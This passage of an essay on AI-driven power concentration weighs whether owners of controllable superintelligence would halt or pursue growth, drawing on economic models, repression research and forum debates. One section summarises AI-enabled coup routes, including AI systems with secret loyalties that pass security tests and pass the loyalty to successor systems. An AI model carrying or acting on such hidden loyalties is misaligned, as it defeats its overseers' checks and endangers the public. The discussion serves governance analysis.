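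1 / (1 − bp(1 + g))

If the ruler freezes the economy, power is worth 1/(1 − 0.931), or about 14.5. Allowing growth is worth more if 0.96 × (1 + g) exceeds 0.98, which means an annual growth rate, g, above about 2.1%. A fairly ordinary growth rate would therefore make up for halving the ruler's expected time in power.

Now give the ruler logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction, and an income a million times what they would have out of power. Being in power is then worth u = ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, in the first year, and growth adds ln(1 + g) with each further year. The total becomes

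u / (1 − bp) + ln(1 + g) × bp / (1 − bp)²

Freezing is worth about 200 to the ruler. If the ruler accepts the higher risk, the first term falls to 157, and growth has to make up the difference of 43. Growth of 10% a year adds only 11. Accepting the risk is worth as much as freezing only if growth reaches about 44% a year.

With a curvature of 2, the value Jones uses in many of his examples, no growth rate would be enough, because the ruler's utility is already so close to its ceiling. Patience also makes the ruler more cautious. If b rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the break-even rate under logarithmic utility rises from 44% to about 61%. A longer horizon favours growth under the Ramsey rule and in Olson's theory, but there growth does not endanger the person who chooses it.

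Surveillance can change the ruler's decision by reducing the political danger of growth:

| Yearly survival if the economy grows | Growth needed, income valued proportionally | Growth needed, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.96 (no surveillance) | 2.1% | 44% |
| 0.97 (surveillance removes half the extra risk) | 1.0% | 18% |
| 0.98 (surveillance removes all of it) | Any | Any |

Once growth is as safe as stasis, a ruler gains from any amount of it. If growth of 10% a year were available, the ruler with logarithmic utility would give up as much as 72% of income every year for surveillance that removed the extra risk of growing.

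So an owner with good means of control may have less reason to stop growth than one without them. Such an owner could watch everyone and let the economy grow, instead of holding back change as in Luhar's essay. However, the surveillance has to reduce the particular dangers that growth creates. If it adds one percentage point to yearly survival whether the economy grows or not, the gap between 0.97 and 0.99 is as wide as before, and the ruler with logarithmic utility still requires about 46%.

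### Why repression has needed people

Surveillance alone has never been enough, because somebody has to read the reports and make the arrests. Rulers mostly rely on preventive repression, stopping opponents from organizing before they can threaten anyone, and they leave this work to security agencies. *Preventive Repression* (Dragu and Przeworski, 2018) models two ways the agents can exploit their position. In "politics", they use their influence to take part of what the ruler gains from holding power, and in "corruption", they enrich themselves by other means. A ruler who fears the population therefore comes to depend on the secret police.

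Some agents also refuse to carry out repression. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) describes officials who disagree with the regime's ideology or have to answer to the people they are supposed to repress. Some also know more than their superiors about a threat, including which protests are "ungovernable", meaning the available tactics will not work. That knowledge makes them useful to the ruler but also gives them opportunities to defy orders.

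This dependence protects the population to some extent. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers come from, because the soldiers may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse orders. AI police and armies would weaken both protections, because successfully controlled systems do not build their own power bases, take bribes or object on principle.

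New technology can help the opposition too, as mobile phones and social media have. In *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, Dragu and Lupu (2021) use a game-theoretic model that includes both effects, and conclude that digital technology may well strengthen authoritarian control overall by making a wide range of human rights abuses easier. In a shorter article, *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022), they add that governments are sometimes slower than activists to learn a new tool but can then put huge resources behind it. Governments did not invent the mobile phone and could not easily keep it from their opponents, whereas the owner of a superintelligence would probably use it first and could decide who else did.

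Whether a ruler tolerates opposition may also depend more on the ruler's ability to suppress it than on character. In the model in *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019), rulers who can fully suppress political action do so and create despotic regimes, while those with more moderate capacity sometimes allow open opposition. If that is right, obedient machines could lead a ruler to stop tolerating opposition without any change in what the ruler wants.

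A robot army would still leave its owner dependent on some people, because somebody has to be able to give the machines orders. An ordinary coup usually requires many officers to cooperate, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plot, but a coup against the owner of a robot army might require only one person with the right credentials. The owner could guard against this by requiring several people to approve every important order, but each of them could then block orders, much as the generals could before the machines replaced them.

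### Whether owners would still invest in people

An owner who needs neither taxes nor soldiers from the population might stop paying for its schools and hospitals. People who expect this call it the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals tend to serve their citizens badly.

Kulveit and colleagues trace public education and voting rights partly to the state's need for capable workers, willing taxpayers and motivated soldiers. They argue that this need disappears if AI does the work, generates the tax revenue and fights the wars.

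In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) argues that once the wealthy and powerful no longer depend on other people's work, they will have an incentive to unwind reforms such as public education and none to support a basic income. He presents this as a tail risk, in an essay without a formal model. In his scenario, growth does not take off, and output could shrink dramatically as AI and robots replace people.

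But Carvalho also attributes the welfare state to fear. In his account, industrialization caused so much upheaval that advanced economies introduced pensions, unemployment insurance and public healthcare to prevent socialist revolution. A government with that motive would keep paying people who produced nothing, as long as they could still revolt.

The two motives lead to different kinds of spending. Schooling makes people more productive, which the owner would no longer need. It may also help them organize, and Acemoglu and Robinson give this as a reason rulers might hold back education even while workers are valuable. Cash, food and entertainment keep people comfortable without making them much more dangerous to the owner. An owner who wanted to prevent unrest for as little money as possible would probably close universities long before stopping monthly cash payments.

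Growth would also make those payments cheap. If output rose to 100 times its present level while the population stayed the same, 1% of it would give everyone today's average income. In the frozen economy, the ruler with logarithmic utility and a 2% annual risk of losing power would benefit from giving up 1% of income if that lowered the annual risk by more than about one in 19,000. If obedient machines had already brought the risk below about one in 26,000, the same payment would not be worth making even if it removed the risk entirely.

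The intelligence curse depends on repression being easy as well as on AI replacing human workers. Owners who no longer need workers still have good reason to share their gains if they fear revolt. If repression keeps them safe, they would share only out of kindness, habit or a wish to be admired.

Gradual disempowerment is a broader idea, in which people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and government without a coup or machine revolt. Kulveit and colleagues describe two versions. In the milder one, relative disempowerment, people may live well on dividends or state payments but no longer have much say. In the more severe one, absolute disempowerment, they cannot meet basic needs, perhaps because demand from machines has raised the price of land and energy. Such payments could prevent absolute disempowerment but not relative disempowerment.

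The argument also applies to rulers. Politicians might keep their offices but rely on AI to recommend laws, write them and explain what existing laws mean, until neither voters nor politicians make the important decisions. Controllable AI would do what its owner intended, but the owner might not understand the choices well enough to have clear intentions about most of them. An owner who approves a thousand proposals a day without reading them could be rich and secure without really setting policy.

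*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such accounts for assuming, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. The political replacement effect is a reason to question that assumption, because a ruler who felt threatened partway through might interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues would probably answer that competition between states forces governments to adopt AI even if they don't want to.

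### Bargaining power after labour

Trammell and Patel accept that workers' economic power helped to spread democracy, but they doubt that democracy has to end when labour loses its value. They argue that people have power if they are needed for production or can destroy something, and that the ability to destroy may remain widespread. They compare power to physical fitness, which people once got from work and can now get at the gym. A society without labour could similarly set out to give people enough power to demand a say in how laws are written and resources allocated.

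They add that redistribution should become easier while democracy lasts. Governments today let people keep much of what they earn so that they keep working and starting businesses, and full automation would remove that reason to limit taxes. Voters also tend to think that income from inherited capital is less fairly earned than wages.

People's destructive power would give an owner a reason to disarm them. Striking workers can stop production, but an employer who gets rid of them loses their work. An owner who disarms someone capable of releasing a virus loses nothing, and most of the public would approve. Preventive repression would therefore target the power to disrupt. That power would give people leverage only if the law protected it and it was in place before the owner became strong enough to take it away.

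Olson's account of how democracy begins supports the same conclusion. He argued that democracy tends to appear when no leader is strong enough to defeat the others, so they agree to share power through a parliament and independent courts, as in England after 1689. The vote spread later, partly because excluded groups could make themselves hard to suppress. A few rival AI owners might reach a similar settlement among themselves, but everyone else would have much less power to demand a place in it if machines had made suppression easy.

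Giving citizens capital instead of income would be one way to protect their position. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an article for Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) rank the main proposals by how much control they give citizens. Their use of AGI (artificial general intelligence) includes robots that can do physical work.

| Proposal | What citizens receive | What they control |
|---|---|---|
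| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | Their votes, through which the state taxes and regulates firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from capital that the state owns | Their votes, through which the state also acts as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares and their dividends | Their own rights as shareholders, wherever the firm moves |
| Basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines or buildings of their own | A device that can redirect, shut down or even destroy them |

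One worry about a basic income is that it would last only as long as the state wants to pay it and can still tax the firms. Trammell and Ho think this may be too fatalistic. Developed countries already make large payments to disabled, destitute and elderly people, whose labour employers do not value highly, and such payments could continue indefinitely. Wealthy people could also make each other pay tax, as taxpayers do today by funding the courts that punish tax evasion.

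The elderly are a weak test of this because they vote, many own property, and most younger people expect to be old one day. Payments to the destitute are better evidence of generosity towards people with little leverage, but in a democracy even the destitute have votes and sympathetic neighbours who work. Trammell and Ho themselves see why people might want a firmer guarantee than an understanding among the rich, which a shock or renegotiation could upset.

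Kill switches are meant to replace the strike by letting citizens turn off some of the machines, just as workers now withhold their labour. Trammell and Ho admit that the idea may sound cartoonish and could be very dangerous if done badly, but they use it to show how far control over capital could go. Owners might have a similar power. Carvalho expects that AI companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike against a country by cutting off access to applications it cannot do without.

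Citizens would also have to keep acquiring new machines that they could turn off. If total capital grew by 15% a year and none of the additions had switches, the machines that citizens could turn off would make up only a quarter of the total after ten years, even if none of them wore out. Owners could then ignore a threat to use the switches, unless the switches controlled something the newer machines still needed, such as the electricity supply.

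## Theory of rivalry: whether competitors would let owners stop growing

An owner who stops growing needs the other owners to stop too if it wants to keep its lead. Once machines can build machines, capital grows about as fast as its owners reinvest, so a small owner who keeps reinvesting eventually overtakes a larger one who has stopped. Tom Davidson estimates in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that physical capital would double about once a year after AI and robots can do all human work. At that rate, if an owner with 90% of the world's capital stopped growing, a rival with the other 10% would catch up in a little over three years. A rival with the remaining 1% would catch an owner with 99% in under seven years, and one with the remaining 0.1% would catch an owner with 99.9% in about ten.

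The larger owner could start growing again when the rival came too close, or use their much larger economy to blockade or bomb the rival. So stasis is possible while rivals exist, but only if somebody is strong enough to stop all of them and well enough informed to do it in time.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

Ordinary growth does not produce an owner that strong. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and if both double every 30 years it will still be eight times the size a century from now. Davidson argues that full automation would change this, because a country could turn its output into more labour, in the form of AI and robots, which would then produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger. He concedes that most economists expect no significant acceleration. His illustration uses the equation

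Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is k times the size of the economy, so a larger economy grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output, the rest of the world has 40, and k is 0.001, which gives initial growth rates of 6% and 4%. The leader's share of world output rises from 60% to 69% after ten years, 86% after 15 and 98% after 16 and a half. Soon afterwards the formula reaches infinity, which no economy can do, but Davidson thinks it plausible that advanced technology could double output in weeks.

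The example gives the leader more than half of world output because the countries producing the rest could otherwise trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States produces only about 25%, but Davidson thinks a lead in AI could lift its share above half. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (A 25% share cannot grow eightfold, but the ratio of American output to everyone else's could go from 1:3 to 8:3, which would give the United States 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

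Breaking off trade would hurt, since no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for instance, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chipmaking machines. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. Each side's share would stay the same, and an economy that doubles every year would recover in about 19 months.

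He takes copying much more seriously. Followers can imitate technology that a leader had to discover, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built its R1 model with training techniques from American companies. Rivals can also train their models on the output of any AI they can rent, and take apart any robot they can buy. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, German workers build robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots.

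To outgrow the world, a leading country would therefore have to ban its own companies from making some very profitable sales. Davidson doubts that the United States would do this as it is now governed. He thinks two other cases are more likely. An American-led bloc might extend today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group that has seized power might use obedient AI to enforce the ban.

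A commenter on Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, thinks secrets would be easier to keep than this, because if AIs did all the research, no human would know anything worth leaking. The commenter argues that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else unless other countries attacked it or cut off its trade. This fits the scenario well, because controllable AI would not leak against its owner's wishes. But the argument covers only secrets that stay inside the data centre, and robots would have to work outside it, where other people could get hold of them.

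Even a leader who succeeded might not be able to stop safely. Davidson points out that the leader would eventually reach the limits of technology, and rivals would then catch up. Taking resources in space could make the lead permanent, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A November 2026 podcast in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter discusses why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could then lock rivals out of space. An owner who wanted to keep the world from changing might therefore have a good reason to industrialize the solar system first.

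### How a small group could get that far

A single company starts much further back, since no company earns as much as 1% of world output, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Davidson still finds it surprisingly plausible that one could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which he values at about $400 trillion. If it acquired $1 trillion of capital and kept its monopoly for another nine months, its capital would have to double every month ($1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion). At one doubling a year, it would need almost nine years. Davidson bet against such fast growth, but later added that it looks more plausible if the company's AI has already rapidly improved its own software.

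Taking over a government would be quicker than outgrowing it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how one person or a very small group might do this, even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else. The leader of an AI company could build systems with a secret loyalty, such as military robots that pass every security test and later carry out a coup. An AI workforce with such a loyalty could pass it on to the next generation of systems without any employee knowing. A few insiders could also use AI with superhuman skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design before anyone else had comparable AI.

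All of these methods work best when advanced AI has only one supplier, so Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy critical systems from several independent providers and that AI companies share their best models with several parties. Competition between companies could protect a country from a coup as well as keep prices down.

A small group might take power without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a country where elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting rich, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

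*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous post that also appeared in Forethought's newsletter, estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. Most of that probability comes from scenarios involving a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

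These figures assume that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people who control it intend. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both assumptions hold would have to halve the 23%. The figures come from combining gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and they have wide ranges. Such a model can help keep one person's guesses consistent, but it doesn't add evidence.

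The 23% also does not measure the chance of having one owner, because twenty people could be one committee or the leaders of several hostile powers, which would behave very differently. The other 77% includes futures in which a few hundred people control everything. The ranking of routes is probably more useful than the percentages, because it rests on the easily checked fact that governments, unlike companies, have armies.

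### Whether AI is a natural monopoly

One owner might also emerge from ordinary competition. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then

C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for any way of dividing Q between two firms. Training an advanced AI model is expensive and answering one more question with it is cheap, so a second firm would seem to waste money by training its own. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly.

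The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026) that the cost of training matters only relative to the size of the market. They compare OpenAI's costs, a speculative $1 billion to train GPT-5 and perhaps $5 billion to run ChatGPT, with its expected 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. A market with that much revenue relative to cost has room for several firms.

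They also argue that an imitator can follow cheaply. Epoch AI researchers estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months, which alone would save an imitator only about 40% after half a year. But the last small improvement in a model takes an enormous amount of computing, so a slightly weaker model costs far less. GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, and in late 2024 DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib put open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about six months behind the best models.

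They also do not expect a large user base to keep the leading company ahead, as it does for a social network. Companies used to improve models mainly with more human-written text, so a large user base might have supplied valuable data. Now the most important method is to let models practise on problems in virtual environments, which engineers can build without any users.

Falling prices suggest that competition was strong in 2025. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for its o3 model in April 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. By April 2026, however, the economics writer Noah Smith thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the business and that Meta and xAI could not keep up. His *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* suggests that cybersecurity could strengthen the two leaders further, since a bank whose attackers use the best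 model may have to buy one just as good.

The same applies to rival owners. Six months is a short delay for a customer who wants cheaper software, but it may be far too long for a state under attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. At ten times today's pace, a six-month lag would equal five years of ordinary progress. Six months would still be short for Davidson's company, which would have to double its capital every three weeks to grow from $1 trillion to $400 trillion before an imitator six months behind caught up.

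The lag could also grow if the leaders stopped selling their best systems. Smith writes that Anthropic delayed the wide release of its Mythos model because it was too good at hacking. An owner who kept a superintelligence for internal use only would give imitators much less to learn from.

Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their analysis. A LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* points out that open-weight models spread the software, but a few companies still supply the hardware needed to run it at scale. Someone who downloads a superintelligent model but can run only one copy could hardly compete with someone who can run a million.

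The argument against monopoly is therefore fairly convincing about the price of AI models, but less so about control over them. Competing companies in the same country are also subject to the same government. If that government took over five of them, control could pass to a single owner even if none of the companies had lost customers.

### Freezing development together

Rivals who cannot beat each other might agree to stop growing. They would have a motive if they resembled the very rich owners in Jones's models, who gain almost nothing from further consumption and have a lot to lose. But they would find it hard to trust each other, as a calculation with invented figures illustrates.

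Suppose two owners each value the present arrangement at 100. One who secretly resumes growth while the other stays frozen will end up ruling alone, but growth is dangerous, so this outcome is worth only 96 to the winner. The loser gets 0. If both resume growth, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 48. Both would therefore like a joint freeze best. If p is the chance that the other owner is really freezing, an owner should freeze only if

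100p ≥ 96p + 48(1 − p)

which requires p to be at least 92%. Two owners who both want stasis could easily end up racing because each is only 90% sure of the other.

Inspections would raise p. The threat of sabotage would reduce the damage when the other side cheats. If an owner who kept to the freeze could wreck a cheater's project in time and restore the old arrangement, being cheated would no longer leave that owner with 0.

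| Chance that sabotage works in time | How sure an owner must be that the other is freezing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 40% | 67% |
| 48% or more | No assurance needed |

Some strategists call this kind of standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It requires targets that the other side can find and reach, but not a treaty or much trust. An owner could bury data centres, scatter them or put them in orbit, although the *ForeWord* podcast lists jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites as ways for rivals to fight a power that dominates space. Better software would be harder to stop, because an owner could run it on existing chips. Both sides would also have to keep improving their spying, sabotage and defences, so research would continue in the fields most likely to upset the balance.

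A freeze is much harder to keep when there are more owners. If each of three owners had a 2% chance of breaking it in any year, the freeze would have a 55% chance of lasting a decade. With ten owners, the chance would be 13%. It would help that only a few factories make the chips, because inspectors could count new ones there.

Governments are not close to a treaty of this kind. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* ("How to slow the AI race", 2026), the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Robert Trager sees little hope for now of a binding agreement between the United States and China on the pace of AI. Each government seems to believe that it must outdo the other. Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, proposes an international body to set standards instead. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*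 (2026) reports that Britain wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027, but that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

Companies have not managed to restrain each other either. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The LessWrong user rahulxyz (2026) complained in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that the companies kept releasing stronger models afterwards. On 29 September, AI executives signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the pledge leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone.

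These were attempts to make AI safer, and owners who wanted to protect their own position might try harder. They would also have more to lose if a rival cheated, because an owner who slowed down alone among rival superintelligences could lose everything, while a company that slows down alone today loses customers and investors.

### One owner, a few or many

A sole owner could choose any of the three aims, because no competitor would punish it for ceasing to grow, and it would not face the foreign threat that pushes rulers towards innovation in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. But stopping growth would require a lot of social control. Any hidden laboratory could grow until it had 0.1% of the world's capital, then catch up in ten years with an owner who had stopped growing, so the owner would have to keep watching everyone who had the skills and the chips. A sole owner who kept growing could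 watch them less closely, since a newcomer would have trouble catching a leader who grew just as fast.

If AI has a few owners, growth is likely even if none of them wants it, especially in energy, chips and weapons. Rivalry would also put some downward pressure on what they paid everyone else. If two equal fortunes earned 20% a year, and one owner gave 5% of the return to the population while the other reinvested everything, the second owner would be about 1.5 times as rich as the first after 50 years. That gap is fairly small, and owners who feared unrest might gladly accept it.

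A few owners could still jointly stop growing if they could inspect or sabotage each other's projects. They would also have to trust their own alliance. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the economy, 51 of whom band together and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the other 25, and so on. He thinks a common ideology or AI-enforced commitments could prevent this. Otherwise, members of a winning coalition would have reason to spy on each other from the start.

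Stasis is least likely if there are many independent owners, because they would find it very hard to organize a freeze and none could safely stop growing alone. Ordinary people might still have little influence. The LessWrong post on power concentration argues that automation moves power from workers to the owners of capital even when those owners compete. Each owner could monitor and placate the people who lived on its land or used its services, and all the owners could buy the tools for this from the same few suppliers.

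## Arguments about owners who can never be removed

An owner who had beaten every rival would still grow old, and two of the harshest regimes of the twentieth century softened only after their ruler died. The economist Bryan Caplan's 2008 book chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* considers whether future rulers could avoid ageing and death.

### What has ended totalitarian rule

The economics website Econlib (2005) published Caplan's highlights from the chapter in advance. He notes that the main totalitarian regimes did not last long. Hitler's lost a world war after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao Zedong died, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives and began moving China towards a market economy.

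Foreign armies destroyed only the Nazi regime. The other two changed because new leaders had different ideas. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarizes Caplan's view that news of how much better freer countries were doing helped change those leaders' thinking. To last, a regime needs successors who believe in it. It could try to shield them from such news, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma, and a regime faces it as long as free countries exist.

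A single world government would not face this dilemma, because it would have no rivals to fall behind and no better country to compare itself with. Technology could also help with succession. Life extension would let the original ruler stay, and surveillance would make doubters easier to find. In another passage, quoted on Econlib, Caplan suggests that a regime could use genetic testing to exclude people likely to become sceptics. Controllable AI might be simpler than any of these, since an owner whose officials are machines would need to recruit few human believers.

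In a passage that Econlib (2008) reproduced, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. That is about 1 in 20,000 a year if the risk is constant. He admitted that he was guessing. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower, but the two estimates may not conflict, because a regime could last a thousand years without being perpetual. 80,000 Hours adds that, to last, a regime would have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate outside competition, resistance at home, and political and social change.

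Caplan also gives a reason why such rulers might prefer stagnation. In lecture notes on dictatorship, he says that growth brings contact with the outside world and free thought, both of which tend to undermine a dictator's authority. A ruler with no rivals left could avoid this danger by stifling growth, without falling behind anyone militarily.

However, AI would weaken a ruler's motive for stagnation as well as the penalty for it. The Soviet Union needed physicists who could think for themselves. One of them, Andrei Sakharov, helped to build its hydrogen bomb and then became its best-known dissident. If machines did the research, an owner could have new weapons and medicines without educating people who might become dissidents. Caplan's argument is therefore better evidence that a world ruler could safely stop growth than that an owner of superintelligence would want to.

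### How AI could preserve a ruler's goals

A ruler could avoid the succession problem by extending their own life, or by building an institution that keeps pursuing their goals after they die. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence would make it technically feasible for such an institution to pursue those goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

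Human institutions drift because their members die and the next generation misunderstands or rejects what the founders wanted. Regular error correction can prevent such drift in digital records. Suppose an archive holds several copies of a record, and every year a machine repairs any copy that differs from the majority. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that most of them go wrong in the same year is about 1 in 330,000 with three copies and about 1 in 8 trillion with nine.

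Even a perfectly preserved text would be hard to apply to situations its writers never imagined, as courts find with old constitutions. An institution could therefore preserve a mind that understands the goals, such as an AI system or, if the technology ever exists, a detailed simulation of the founder's brain. Officials could ask it about each new problem and then restore it from the original copy, so that centuries of answering questions would not change its views.

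In this scenario, AI systems with the same goals would act on the answers. They would run the economy, the police and the army, and check each other for errors and disloyalty. If the institution controlled most of the world's economic and military power from the start, it could defeat any challenger while the challenger was still weak.

Such an institution could still fail. The calculation about copies assumes that they go wrong independently, but a hacker who found a flaw in the software might corrupt all nine at once. If developers had slightly misread the founder's goals, the system would preserve the mistake just as reliably. Several founders might disagree about what to preserve, or deliberately leave their successors a way to change it. A natural disaster or an alien civilization could also destroy the institution.

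This kind of lock-in also requires AI with goals, unlike the AI in Luhar's essay. Machines that defend a dead person's wishes for a million years are agents. A system that only answers questions can't do this, because it needs someone to ask them. So if the AI is non-agentic, the owner has to live indefinitely or find a successor, and therefore still faces Caplan's dilemma.

Lock-in preserves whatever goal the founders choose, so it doesn't have to mean stasis. If they chose to maximize output, the institution would enforce growth. Their choice would depend on what they wanted when they set up the institution, and on whether secure power had already changed them.

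### Whether secure power makes rulers kinder

Two writers on the forum LessWrong, Seth Herd and the pseudonymous cousin_it, debated this in 2026. They exchanged private drafts for about a month, each revising to answer the other's points. They still disagreed after about ten rounds, when they published the result.

Herd thinks that if one powerful person gained lasting control of an obedient superintelligence, the chance of a good or very good outcome would be 90–99%. He assumes that most people feel more goodwill than ill will towards others. In his view, powerful people have behaved badly mainly because they needed something from their victims, feared for their own safety or had bad information. He argues that an owner with secure power would have none of these problems and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing. He also expects that most owners would become better people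 over decades or centuries of safe reflection, with honest advice from the AI.

Herd's example of need is late Russian serfdom, where freeing the serfs would have impoverished the nobles who owned them. King Leopold II of Belgium similarly brutalized the Congolese for rubber. cousin_it also cites Leopold, but argues that he treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly because he had so much more power over the Congolese. He adds that the early United States didn't need the labour of Native Americans, and that this did not protect them.

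Herd replies that settlers were also driven by a kind of need, because they wanted other people's land, and that an owner with superintelligence could get resources without taking them from anyone. This is plausible for an owner who wants a comfortable life, but less so for the owners Trammell and Patel describe, who never tire of accumulating capital and would have a use for every square kilometre. In this respect, an owner who wants to keep the world as it is may be less dangerous to other people than one who wants the fastest possible growth.

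Fear has made rulers crueller. Herd points out that most monarchs risked death or torture for themselves and their families if they lost power. But an owner has to go through a dangerous period before becoming secure, and Herd accepts that this transition could be bad. Surveillance that an owner built while afraid might stay in place afterwards, if only because nobody could force the owner to remove it.

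The twentieth century also provides evidence that need and fear don't explain rulers' cruelty. According to *The Totalitarian Threat*, brutal governments killed more than 100 million civilians, yet only a small fraction of the brutality was necessary to keep power. Its main purpose was to turn ordinary people into willing servants of their rulers. Rulers with that aim might have continued the brutality even if no one could have threatened their power.

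Herd would attribute many of these deaths to bad information. He says famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though he notes that this depends on how one counts deaths that rulers foresaw and accepted. He describes a Soviet regional party chief who promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production. The chief's officials slaughtered so many animals that they crippled production in later years, and the chief killed himself. Superintelligent advice would probably have prevented this, but it would help less against a ruler who correctly understands the suffering a programme will cause and thinks the result is worth it. cousin_it gives the examples of a ruler who imposes conversion therapy on gay people and one who tries to create a "New Soviet Man".

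cousin_it also doubts that the ruler would accept honest advice. Rulers have always wanted yes-men, he argues, and the US government has already demanded that Anthropic's AI not restrict it. Herd answers that the ruler would have to tell a superintelligence explicitly to soften its answers, and would remember having done so. Ordinary self-deception is easier because people do not notice it. But Herd also concedes that people tend to avoid anyone who raises painful questions, and that this could lead a ruler to ask for flattery. Those who flatter them today are after a salary or a favour, and some rulers enjoy it anyway.

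### Whether rulers would use their time to improve

The last part of Herd's case is the least certain, because it concerns living for centuries, which nobody has done. One commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent, since they often make moral progress only when hardship or discontent forces them to. The commenter compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for, never faces a challenge they did not choose, and so is unlikely to grow into the best version of themselves.

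Herd doubts that anyone would choose an unimaginative future and never change their mind, even if it took them a very long time. The same commenter objected that the ruler could make some other, stranger change first. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let a be the yearly chance that the ruler asks the AI for help in becoming a better person, and c the yearly chance of a different, irreversible request, such as to be made permanently content. The chance that the improvement comes first is

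a / (a + c)

If a ruler has a 1% chance each year of improving and a 1% chance of making an irreversible request, improvement comes first in half of all cases. If the irreversible request is nine times as likely as improvement, improvement comes first in only 10% of cases. The formula does not include the length of the ruler's life, so immortality alone cannot guarantee that a ruler will eventually improve.

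The AI's advice would also influence where this reflection led. Herd expects most people to end up with roughly libertarian utilitarianism, in which the ruler tries to make everyone better off, leaves them free, and keeps a large share of resources for personal projects. The commenter thought this far too specific. An AI could truthfully tell a ruler that they would be happier if they studied Confucianism, Christianity, or a new ideology the AI had designed for the purpose. The people who trained the AI might therefore influence the long-run future more than the ruler's character did. Herd replied that rulers need not change their values, because someone who cares even slightly about other people can tell the AI to improve those people's lives.

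Another commenter pointed out that many people today are physically safe and still worry about what others think of them. A ruler with the same worry might want to control culture and opinion. Herd agreed that social standing would still matter, but thought the easiest way to earn admiration would be to give people what they want. He added that a ruler could instead have the AI make everyone admire the ruler, and that this need not be very harmful in itself. It would still be social control, and people made to admire their ruler could hardly judge whether the ruler deserved it.

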